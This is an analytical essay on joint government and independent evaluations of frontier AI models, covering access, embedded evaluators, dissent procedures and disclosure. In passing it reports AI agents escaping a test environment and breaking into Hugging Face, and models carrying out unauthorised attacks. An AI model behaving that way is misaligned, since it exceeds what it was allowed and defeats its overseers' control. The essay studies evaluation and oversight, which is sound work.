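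People who believed the findings did not reliably act on them. Fifteen months after publication, a follow-up group judged that two-thirds of the 64 recommendations had produced at least some good results, mostly in the standards and accountability of aid organisations. It found no progress on preventing genocide or on coordinating policy at the UN. The steering committee, the only body in which all the sponsors could be asked what they had done, stopped meeting in 1997.

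Attempts to organise later evaluations on this scale, after Hurricane Mitch in 1998 and the Kosovo conflict in 1999, failed. ALNAP is a network of aid organisations that grew partly out of the Rwanda work. According to its *Joint evaluations coming of age* (2008), the second evaluation of the whole aid system came only in 2005 and 2006, after the Indian Ocean tsunami. It is easier for governments that fear a joint evaluation to let nobody organise it than to suppress its findings. The lack of a joint assessment of the newest American AI models may be a similar case, though there is no evidence that anyone planned one.

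### Written rules for sponsors who disagree

The OECD later turned experience with joint work into guidance, which it updated in *Guidance for Managing Joint Evaluations* (2006). In 2010 its aid committee endorsed general standards for evaluators, but neither the guidance nor the standards are binding. The OECD's *Evaluating Development Co-operation*, which summarizes both, includes a rule for handling complaints about a draft. If a sponsor or another interested party disputes a checkable fact, the evaluators investigate and correct the draft where necessary. If the dispute is over an opinion or interpretation, they print the objection word for word in a footnote or annex.

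AI evaluators could adopt this rule almost unchanged. A developer who thinks a score is wrong would get a new check, while one who thinks "significant risk" is too strong would get a footnote. Under the standards, members of the evaluation team may also dissociate themselves from judgements they disagree with, and the report should disclose any obstruction that may have affected the findings. A joint report under such a rule would have to mention if a partner lost access halfway through.

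The OECD expects joint evaluations to make findings more legitimate and to spare aid-receiving countries repeated separate inquiries. It also warns that reaching consensus takes time and money, and that delays can make the results less relevant. The Rwanda evaluation took 15 months. That was quick for its size and soon enough to influence later inquiries, but it would be far too slow for evaluating a new AI model.

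## Who can keep an evaluator out

The donors who wanted to evaluate aid to Rwanda could go ahead without the governments that objected. Evaluators of an unreleased AI model cannot go ahead if its developer objects, because the model exists only on the developer's computers. A developer can turn a joint evaluation into an evaluation by one partner by admitting that partner and refusing the other. A government with power over the developer can force it to do this.

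### Testing by invitation

EU law gives regulators some rights of access to AI models, but UK AISI and its American counterpart test models under voluntary agreements with developers. NIST announced that the American centre would receive major new models before and after their release under memoranda it signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Its May 2026 agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI also cover both stages, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

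A company may have legitimate reasons to limit the number of evaluators. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* warns that if every government develops its own standards, companies could face a patchwork of overlapping tests. Each evaluator also takes up staff time and is another place where secrets can leak. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally pass know-how between them.

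The developer's home government can overrule its choice of who gets access. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that required Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. The department restored Mythos 5 access for a group of trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cited a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for their lists of partners with early access. A White House official denied that the government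 approves releases and called the companies' participation voluntary.

Removing a partner undoes the protection that separate publication offers, because an institute that never sees the model has no results to publish. In the earlier example with a 20% risk of capture, the risk of suppression would go back up from 4% to 20%. The damage is greater if the government that shuts out a foreign institute already controls its own, because the risk of suppression would then rise from 20% to 100%.

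Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can stop evaluators from testing it. This may help explain why the joint reports moved from American models to Chinese ones. A joint report on an unreleased American model needs the developer's consent and, since the summer of 2026, probably the US government's tolerance.

### The dispute of September 2026

In June a British minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had used both Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the debate). On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only, and UK AISI had not tested it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing. British officials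 told the Financial Times they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, explained the gap in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The exclusion of every foreign organisation makes it less likely that Anthropic was punishing UK AISI for its recent report on unauthorised behaviour by Mythos 5. Anthropic said when it announced the model that it was working with the US government to widen access to US and foreign partners as soon as possible, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

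On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. Its sources were a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter (CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). All three sources were anonymous, but they included officials of both governments, which makes the report hard to dismiss.

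The American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with America's partners. This is a serious reason if a model can find unknown software flaws, since the government may want to fix its own systems first. The official added that the companies were American and that this was "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). But only weeks earlier, UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either the Americans had finished with Astra first, or the policy, which Bloomberg called a change, was newer than the official suggested.

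The security argument is also stronger for some models than for others. Mythos 5.1 was available only to selected American organisations, so the British institute could not test it as a customer. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, the request also concerned Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. Keeping a model from British scientists protects little once it is on sale, although the scientists might still want a version without safeguards, which customers can't buy.

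The White House's request to test first could in effect exclude the British, even though it formally left them free to test afterwards. If a company allows three weeks for outside tests and the American review takes all three, the British institute starts on release day, too late for its findings to affect the decision to release. The companies were legally free to refuse the request, but it came from a government that had forced Anthropic's strongest models offline three months earlier.

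The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, then headed by Sean Cairncross, who had reportedly told the American centre in June to stop publishing its assessments. If both reports are right, the same office interfered with the American centre's publications and the British institute's access to models. The two institutes answer to different ministers, but they are not fully independent when evaluating American models, because the US government can influence the British institute through the developers.

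De Zoete wrote publicly that the institute's trusted relationships let it test models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps", citing GPT-6 Astra. A spokesperson said the institute was still working closely with the US government and both companies, and that AI risks "do not stop at national borders". Neither statement included a complaint about the request, perhaps because the institute needs to be invited back.

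When access is voluntary, the more open company can end up looking worse. OpenAI gave the institute access and then faced its awkward report on Astra's unauthorised attacks, while Anthropic faced no British pre-release findings on Mythos 5.1.

In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to the Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he did not name every model, and ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Google was not one of the companies in the reported request, so the evaluation of Argon is little evidence of whether the White House had relented. Narayan was confident that talks with the Americans had secured access, but he conceded that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about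 the permanence of any outcome".

### What different kinds of access allow

An evaluator who gets in may still see very little. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it and time to test it. The table applies these distinctions to four common situations.

| Access | What the evaluator can use | What the results can show | What remains uncertain |
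|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product, with its safeguards and usage limits | What an ordinary user can get from it | Whether safeguards are hiding a dangerous ability |
| Safeguards removed | A version that does not refuse, with its filters off | Roughly what the model can do, and how much the safeguards prevent | Rare behaviour, and abilities that prompts fail to bring out |
| Model internals | The calculations inside the model, and the means to train it further | Whether retraining or tampering brings out hidden abilities | How the company built the model and will use it |
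| Staff and records | Internal tests, training details, incident records and the people responsible | Whether the company's claims match its own evidence | Anything the company did not record or show |

Testing the public product is the weakest option, partly because usage limits may leave the evaluator with too few answers for a reliable statistic. Removing the safeguards helps a great deal, but the evaluator still sees only the model's output. If that output includes the model's written reasoning, it can help the evaluator tell whether the model refused a task or was unable to do it.

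Access to a model's internals can greatly reduce the number of times an evaluator has to repeat a question. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. But the model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and an evaluator who can read those probabilities could find the dangerous answer with a single question. The same probabilities can help an outsider work out the model's size and design, so developers are wary of sharing them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most such risks with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and records of what each evaluator did.

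One proposal sets out three standard levels of access for evaluators. The lowest, with only the model's output and minimal information, might be enough for a minor update. Partial access to the internals and substantial information would suit a model with a significant jump in ability. Full access would be kept for the largest advances, or for cases where the decision to release depends on the result. At every level, evaluators also need time to rerun tests and fix faulty ones. UK AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

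In a joint evaluation, a developer could exploit these differences in access without excluding anybody. Suppose it gives one institute a version without safeguards and the other only the public product. The first institute reports that the model can write a working cyberattack, and the second reports that it refuses to. Both are right, but the company can quote only the second result, and readers may think the institutes disagree. The second institute also cannot confirm the first's finding if someone silences its partner. Equal access is possible, at least when governments are on good terms. In an earlier collaboration, Anthropic and OpenAI worked with both the British and American institutes, and the British AI Security Institute credited the companies with sharing non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

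### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators have the best chance of seeing a company's records and questioning its staff. Several companies began to favour embedding them in September 2026, while UK AISI's access was in doubt. On 9 September Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Three days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would also give outside evaluators more access. Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft made similar statements. Despite these public statements, the executives could still decide whom to admit and on what terms.

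On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside testing, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what those terms should be. Its more than 100 signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency. Many others run or work for organisations that test AI and might get the work. That is a reason to read the letter critically, though they also know from experience how companies restrict evaluators.

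The letter's first condition is independence. An AI company should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on the findings. The evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest and keep full editorial control. Companies may still pay for the work under these terms.

Next, the letter asks each company to embed several evaluation organisations, with expertise across the main areas of risk, and to let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's employees. This condition is the closest to a joint evaluation. It could protect a finding if two organisations examined the same risk, but a company could also comply by giving each risk to a different organisation. Since the company admits all of them, it could also exclude all of them at once.

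Under the third condition, evaluators should be open about their methods, their findings, the access they had and the terms they agreed to. The letter calls for narrower confidentiality agreements and direct, unfiltered contact with the company's board. Companies could ask for redactions before publication, but only for a limited time and for specified reasons such as security or privacy.

The letter then calls for protecting evaluators from retaliation, such as lawsuits and loss of funding, when they choose reasonable methods or reach unflattering conclusions. It does not mention the easiest form of retaliation, which is not inviting the evaluator back. A company that does this need not give a reason, and outsiders may never learn that it considered inviting the evaluator again.

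The fifth condition is that evaluators have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' data. They would use the same systems and offices as the senior staff who assess similar risks, and could talk to employees privately. This is more demanding than the Forum's existing standard, AEF-1, which Charnock and colleagues describe as requiring "sufficient" technical access for the property under test. A company and an evaluator can disagree about what is sufficient, but the evaluator can check fairly easily whether a senior employee can open a file that it cannot.

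Even if every company accepted all five conditions, UK AISI could still have been kept from evaluating Mythos 5.1. The letter covers interference by the companies under evaluation, but it has no remedy for cases where a government asks those companies to keep an evaluator out.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's internal records of the incident and published a report on its scale and how the agents behaved. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them linked their dismissal to contact with outside evaluators.

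Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation. He wrote that the company told him, only in conversation and without details, that it had dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. These accounts come from *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, published by KJZZ. Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once had access to it for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove that access.

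OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had all "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company did not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI also said it agreed with the researchers' call for continued work with outsiders. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, had earlier reported, citing unnamed sources, that the dismissals concerned confidential information shared with a safety organisation. METR declined to comment.

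These statements are not enough to determine who is right. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, and it may have legal reasons for that. The researchers have an obvious interest in the more flattering explanation. Korbak reported what OpenAI had told him about METR, but said he believed the real cause was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of* (2026)).

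The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI was justified. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job. Colleagues who don't know why he was dismissed can't tell which conversations are safe, and the cautious ones will say less to the next evaluator. The Forum's letter would give evaluators candid private conversations with staff, but it would protect only the evaluators from retaliation. A company that takes embedded evaluators seriously could address this by telling employees in writing what they may share and showing evaluators those instructions.

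## How joint reports handle disagreement

Evaluators with equal access to a model can still disagree about what they found. The open letter of September 2026 asks companies to let embedded evaluators say when they disagree. If evaluators write a joint report, they also need a way to settle or record their disagreements. Institutions that publish together use four main procedures, often in combination.

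| Procedure | Who settles the wording | What a member who disagrees can do |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus text | All members | Withhold agreement until the others change or drop the passage |
| Line-by-line approval | Government delegates, with the scientists present | Block a sentence |
| Recorded dissent | A majority or a chair | Have an objection printed |
| Separate reports | Each institution for itself | Publish its own findings |

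### The Network's narrow consensus

The ten-member international Network works mainly by consensus. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement from the members' discussions in late 2025, such as setting objectives before testing and estimating uncertainty. It also lists five open questions. The members had not settled what evaluators should keep secret or how flexible a report template should be. They also disagreed over whether a test needs a "risk model", meaning a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm.

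In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guidance is for evaluators who use existing tests, and it covers tests that software can grade, mostly tests of ability. It leaves out red teaming, agent tests, uplift studies and propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also leaves out the interpretation of results. UK AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations would fall outside the guidance for at least two reasons, since it concerned both an agent and its propensities.

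The Network gave reasons for most of these omissions. Automated tests are consistent and easy to run in large numbers, and new evaluators will probably start with them. Agent tests raise further problems that other publications cover in more depth, and the research organisation RAND has already published advice on uplift studies. The Network may cover the missing subjects later. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), agents will get particular attention next.

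These are sensible reasons, and no published draft shows a member demanding a cut. But inexperience doesn't explain the omissions, since the members had jointly tested safeguards in February 2025 and agents in July 2025. The Network gave no reason for leaving out interpretation, but the dispute over risk models may explain it. Institutes that cannot agree on whether a score needs a link to real harm will struggle to agree on what the score means for safety. Governments' interests are also most likely to clash over interpretation, as the different accounts of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones suggest. It is plausible, though unproven, that the members could not have agreed on a wider subject than the narrow one they agreed on.

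Three institutes each addressed one of the open questions under their own names. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, France's about priorities when money and time are short, and Canada's about what to disclose. The Canadian institute argued for as much transparency as possible while withholding dangerous test questions and ways of breaking safeguards. The Network could publish these views without asking all ten members to adopt them.

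Even a narrow consensus can help partners who get conflicting results. The Network advises evaluators to keep full records of each test, including the model's version and settings, and to state whether the model's safeguards were on, so that partners can trace a gap in scores to its cause. It also endorses registering test plans in advance, an idea its members had discussed earlier.

Two institutes could follow all this advice and still report very different scores. The Network suggests using 70% to 80% of a test's questions to tune the prompts and settings, and only the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. With Cybench's 40 hacking challenges, that leaves 8 to 12, so a single extra success would raise the score by 8 to 12.5 points. (The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and puts more weight on the absolute number of questions.)

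### Line-by-line approval by governments

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, gives governments much more control over wording. Scientists write the full report. Government delegates then go through its Summary for Policymakers sentence by sentence, with the scientists in the room, and must reach consensus. Because governments have agreed to the wording, they find it harder to disown the summary later.

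In an open letter of April 2014, the economist Robert Stavins described how this can go wrong. He had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation in the IPCC's report on cutting emissions. In Berlin, government delegates would accept the part of the summary based on his chapter only without the passages that made any government uncomfortable, which cut about three-quarters of the text. One or two countries could get a sentence removed. Governments also removed the summary's figures grouping countries' emissions by income.

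Some deletions are easier to defend than others. Navroz Dubash and two others who helped write the same IPCC report argued in *Science* that the way scientists group countries has political implications. A delegate who objects to a grouping may therefore be pointing out a choice that the scientists made, perhaps without noticing it.

Berlin was also unusual. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach et al., 2016) compared drafts with approved texts and found that government review and approval generally made the summaries longer, by 17% to 53% in recent reports. The exceptions were politically sensitive passages on which governments failed to agree. Length is a crude measure, since a government can weaken a finding by adding qualifications to it. Still, the study makes it unlikely that governments routinely gut these summaries. They seem to cut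 findings that affect their own interests, which in a joint AI report would probably be those about a domestic company's model.

The full IPCC report limits the damage when government delegates cut material from the summary. Stavins's chapter kept what they had struck, so anyone could compare the two. Governments that insist on approving the summary of an AI evaluation would do less harm if the evaluators had already published their full results.

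A supermajority rule would take the veto away from single governments. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes that an advisory council be able to change the language of the panel's report only if two-thirds of its members approve each amendment. Two-thirds could also approve the final report if consensus failed, and the proposal provides for notes of dissent. In a council of 30, deleting a sentence would take 20 governments acting together.

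The UN's panel published its preliminary report in July 2026. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the report smooths over disagreement and discloses only that no member endorses every point. Readers therefore know that members disagreed, but not about which findings.

Governments may give little weight to an assessment they had no part in. Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. He writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible ones.

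### A report whose scientists have the last word

Governments can comment on the International AI Safety Report but do not vote on it. The UK government said the report's guiding principles drew on good practice at bodies such as the IPCC, but it did not copy the IPCC's approval procedure. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appoints the writers and has the final say on scope and wording. Governments nominate the members of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. A panel member who still objects to the near-final text may have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. The report makes no policy recommendations, which removes one likely source of objections.

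Only one of the 32 panel members, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, used this right in the interim edition. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) includes two notes from him. He thought the tone excessively negative and feared that policymakers might conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also called the lack of material on human-rights assessments a significant omission. The notes take up less than a page, and readers can see exactly what he disputed. The other 31 members may have been satisfied, or may have thought a formal objection wasn't worth the effort. The contributors did say collectively that they still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major".

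The tables of contents of the next two editions list no section for differing views, although the rules also allow such views in footnotes. The original rules covered only the first report and its interim version, and called for a review before any further reports. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page, updated in July 2025 while the second report was in preparation, still said that the report could note dissenting views.

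The writers mostly describe disagreement in the text. In the interim edition they wrote that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) gives a later example, in which some experts expect new jobs to offset the losses from AI and others expect lower employment and wages. This approach is useful for describing a whole field, but it doesn't show how many experts hold each view or whether those who know most about the subject are on one side.

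The United States did not back the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. The 2025 edition (Bengio, 2025) lists a US Commerce Department official among the nominees of 30 countries. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists nominees only from the other 29, including China, India, France and the UK. Bengio said that the US government had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. It has given no public reason, so it may have objected to particular findings or to international reports of this kind in general. Seoighe's short objections were far more informative than the withdrawal of the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

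The withdrawal did not stop the report, whereas a similar objection could have stopped one at the IPCC. But the support of the other 29 countries means less than an IPCC approval. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) describes the report as backed by a panel of nominees. The nominees gave only technical feedback. A disclaimer states that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, so a minister can disown a finding without breaking a promise.

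The arrangement also depends heavily on its chair, Bengio. The British government chose him and owns the copyright, and UK AISI supplied nine of the 14 members of the 2026 secretariat. Bengio has written that the government agreed to the scientists' complete independence, and his reputation would make interference politically damaging. A less eminent chair with the same powers could be easier to influence than 30 governments watching one another.

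Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" from the most advanced AI, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. They said that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including the UN panel, cover the wider issues. They still covered disputed subjects such as loss of control and AI's effect on jobs, so they do not seem to have narrowed the scope to avoid controversy.

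### The Iraq estimate of 2002

A recorded dissent protects a finding only if it reaches the readers who need it. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies completed a secret joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, to which they could attach dissenting views. Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and had sought aluminium tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which employed the government's leading centrifuge experts, agreed that the programme had restarted but thought the tubes were probably for something else. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not find the evidence for a restart compelling. The Air Force's intelligence chief doubted that Iraq was developing its drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons.

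A few days later the CIA published an unclassified version. It said only that "some" specialists believed Iraq wanted the tubes for conventional weapons. It left out the Air Force's dissent on the drones and named none of the agencies that disagreed. In 2004 the Senate's intelligence committee criticised these omissions in its report on prewar intelligence, because the dissenting agencies were widely regarded as the main experts on the tubes and the drones.

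Congress voted to authorise war a week after the CIA published its public version of the estimate. The White House released the estimate's key judgements, including the dissents, in July 2003, four months after the invasion. American inspectors later found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, and concluded that the tubes were for rockets. Members of Congress could read the secret version before they voted, so including the dissents in the public version might not have changed the result, but it would have let outside experts examine the disagreement while the decision was still open.

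The word "some" hid the most useful fact about the dispute over the tubes, that the specialists were on the losing side. The same could happen if a biology institute and a cybersecurity institute disagreed about a model's ability to help make a pathogen, and their joint summary said only that one partner had reservations. Readers would need to know which partner, and the dissent would have to appear in both the summary and the press release, since many readers see nothing else.

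### The European rule for medicines

European countries have a procedure for dissent that would suit AI evaluations well. Since January 2025, national bodies have jointly assessed new cancer drugs and some advanced therapies under a 2021 EU regulation, comparing their clinical effects with those of existing treatments. The bodies try to reach consensus on each report. If they fail, the regulation requires the report to include the differing scientific opinions and the scientific grounds for them, and the report then counts as endorsed.

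A national body that disagrees with the assessment cannot delay it, but the majority must include that body's opinion. Because the dissenters must give scientific grounds, a minister who wanted an objection for commercial reasons would need scientists willing to justify it in public. The system is less than two years old, so it is too early to know how willing national bodies will be to contradict their colleagues.

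The regulation also keeps the assessors from judging a drug's overall value. Each country draws its own conclusions about that and decides what to pay for. This also narrows the joint report, but everyone knows in advance that each country will answer the question it leaves out. The Network's guidance does not assign anyone to interpret AI results. A joint AI report could follow the European approach by giving the measurements and the evaluators' reasons for disagreeing, and leaving each government to decide what to do about the AI model.

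### How readers react to visible dissent

Partners who want to keep their disagreements private can point to evidence that readers lose confidence when experts disagree in public. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, ran a survey experiment that varied how sure scientists appeared to be about an environmental problem. Even modest dissent reduced support for policies to address it, whatever the respondents' socioeconomic background. Ding, Maibach and colleagues, in *Support for climate policy and societal action are linked to perceptions about scientific agreement*, found that people who believed scientists disagreed about global warming were less certain that it was happening and less supportive of climate policy. This is a correlation, and the causation could run either way, since people who dislike climate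 policy may prefer to think that scientists are divided.

These studies measure support for a policy, not trust in a report. They also concern a subject on which the scientific majority is right, so hiding a dissent would have made readers' beliefs more accurate, whereas in the Iraq case hiding dissent made them less accurate. The experiments show that people react to dissent, but not whether they react too much.

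Unanimous experts may not persuade people if opponents can portray them as political. *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change* reports an experiment with 1,329 Americans in July 2014, in which politicisation weakened the effect of a statement about scientific consensus on nearly all participants who identified with a party. AI testing is already a political issue in the United States, so an agreed text may win over fewer sceptics than its writers hope.

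Studies of the US Supreme Court differ on whether dissent weakens public support for a ruling. In *Courting the Public* (2009), Zink, Spriggs and Scott varied the size of the majority in accounts of the Court's rulings. People were more willing to accept unanimous rulings, even ones that went against their politics. In *Perceptions of a Polarized Court* (2018), Michael Salamone concludes that dissent may help the Court win support for a ruling by appealing to democratic values. But people expect judges to argue, and may be less tolerant of scientists who cannot agree on a measurement.

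### What unanimity is worth

Visible dissent lowers confidence in the report that contains it but makes unanimous reports more informative. Suppose three evaluators each judge correctly 80% of the time whether a model is dangerous, their errors are independent, and half of all models are dangerous. If they publish only the majority's verdict, it will be right about 90% of the time, and readers will have no basis for trusting one report more than another.

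If the evaluators also publish their votes, readers can tell strong verdicts from weak ones. A unanimous verdict is right 98% of the time, while a two-to-one verdict is right 80% of the time, no better than a single evaluator's. Readers who see a dissent are therefore right to lower their confidence from 90% to 80%. Evaluators who hide dissents to protect their credibility lead readers to trust split verdicts too much and unanimous ones too little.

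Unanimity in a joint report is informative only if dissenters speak up. If half of the outvoted evaluators sign anyway, to be polite or to please a minister, apparently unanimous verdicts will be right only 93% of the time. If all of them sign, the figure falls back to 90%, because agreement no longer carries any information. Readers of a joint report with no dissents therefore need to know whether the partners had a right to record dissent, and whether anyone has ever used that right.

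A captured evaluator can abuse the right to dissent. Its objection to a sound, otherwise unanimous warning can make a verdict that deserves 98% confidence seem to deserve only 80%. If Aklin and Urpelainen's result carries over to AI, even a modest objection could weaken public support for acting on the warning. But a veto would let the same evaluator block the warning entirely. The European requirement to state the scientific grounds for an objection also helps, because other experts can check whether the objection rests on any evidence.

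Dissenters take a greater risk when their dissent is public. The EU's Court of Justice publishes a single judgment in each case and keeps its judges' votes secret. Supporters argue that this protects judges from the governments that decide whether to reappoint them. *The Judicial Trilemma* (Dunoff and Pollack, 2017) argues that an international court can have at most two of three things in full: independent judges, judges who answer to governments, and published individual votes. If governments can replace a judge and see how the judge voted, they can punish an unwelcome vote.

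The directors of government AI institutes are in a weaker position than those judges, as Collin Burns's four days at the American centre suggest. Secret votes would protect them less, because a minister can ask the institute what its scientists concluded.

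## What joint reports disclose and withhold

To weigh an agreed verdict or a dissent, readers need to know how the evaluators reached it and who could change the text. A joint report should therefore state:

- which partner ran each test, so that readers can tell two independent results from one result with two signatures
- what access each partner had, including the version of the model, the safeguards in place and the time allowed
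- who read the draft before publication, and what changed afterwards
- who could delete text or delay the report, and on what grounds
- what anyone removed, at least by subject
- what money, jobs or access tie each partner to the developer or to a government with an interest in the result

### What published evaluations leave out

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators publish most of this information in a standard form. An audit card would state who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work.

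To find out how much of this evaluators already disclose, the researchers scored 20 reports on frontier models that developers and outside evaluators published between 2023 and early 2025, giving each report up to two points on each of nine items. The reports did fairly well on what the evaluators tested (1.25 on average) and how they tested it (1.15). They averaged only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on "integrity", which covers how evaluators are selected and paid. Only three reports gave any details about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those details mostly concerned people hired to provide a human comparison. No report stated what would make its results out of date.

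The British and American institutes' joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 were among the best overall, but both scored zero on integrity. A zero is less damning for a government institute than for a private firm, since the institute's funding is public and NIST had announced its agreements with the developers. Readers still had to find this information outside the reports, and knowing that an agreement existed didn't show them who could delete text.

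Staufer and colleagues measured how fully a report describes an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was. A report could get full marks for review by stating that there had been none. Their three-point scale is also coarse. Evaluators had little outside encouragement to disclose more. Of the 21 laws, voluntary standards and company policies the researchers examined, eight called for disclosures about integrity and only two for disclosures about access and resources.

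An audit card describes the terms of an evaluation after the fact. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard is meant to improve those terms by setting minimum conditions that evaluators and developers accept beforehand. The Forum cites early adoption by METR and two other testing organisations, Transluce and SecureBio, but concedes that far more work is needed. The two approaches complement each other, since an evaluator could accept weak terms and disclose them fully, or negotiate strong terms and not disclose them.

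Like dissents, these disclosures belong in the summary. Experts interviewed for the audit-card study said policymakers have little time or technical background and often read evaluations only at a high level.

### Reasons for secrecy

Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to withhold information. The Canadian institute proposes "selective disclosure" in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED). The proposal would withhold three kinds of material, including dangerous test questions and ways of breaking safeguards.

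The third is test questions that could end up in the training data of later models. A model that has already seen the questions may score well without being able to solve new ones. Evaluators can check for this contamination by holding back a few questions, but ISED thinks they would have to withhold a large share to reduce it much, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training.

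Under the proposal, the amount of detail also depends on the audience. The public gets enough to understand the results. Governments, oversight bodies and other members of the international Network can get more sensitive material under suitable controls, and the developer learns of the vulnerabilities it needs to fix. An evaluator that withholds a set of questions should still explain how it created and checked them, and might publish invented examples.

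Much of the information readers need carries no such risk. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival model that scores 87 may not be better. Publishing that interval would not help anyone build a weapon, and neither would disclosing the evaluator's relationship with the developer, which the Canadian proposal also recommends.

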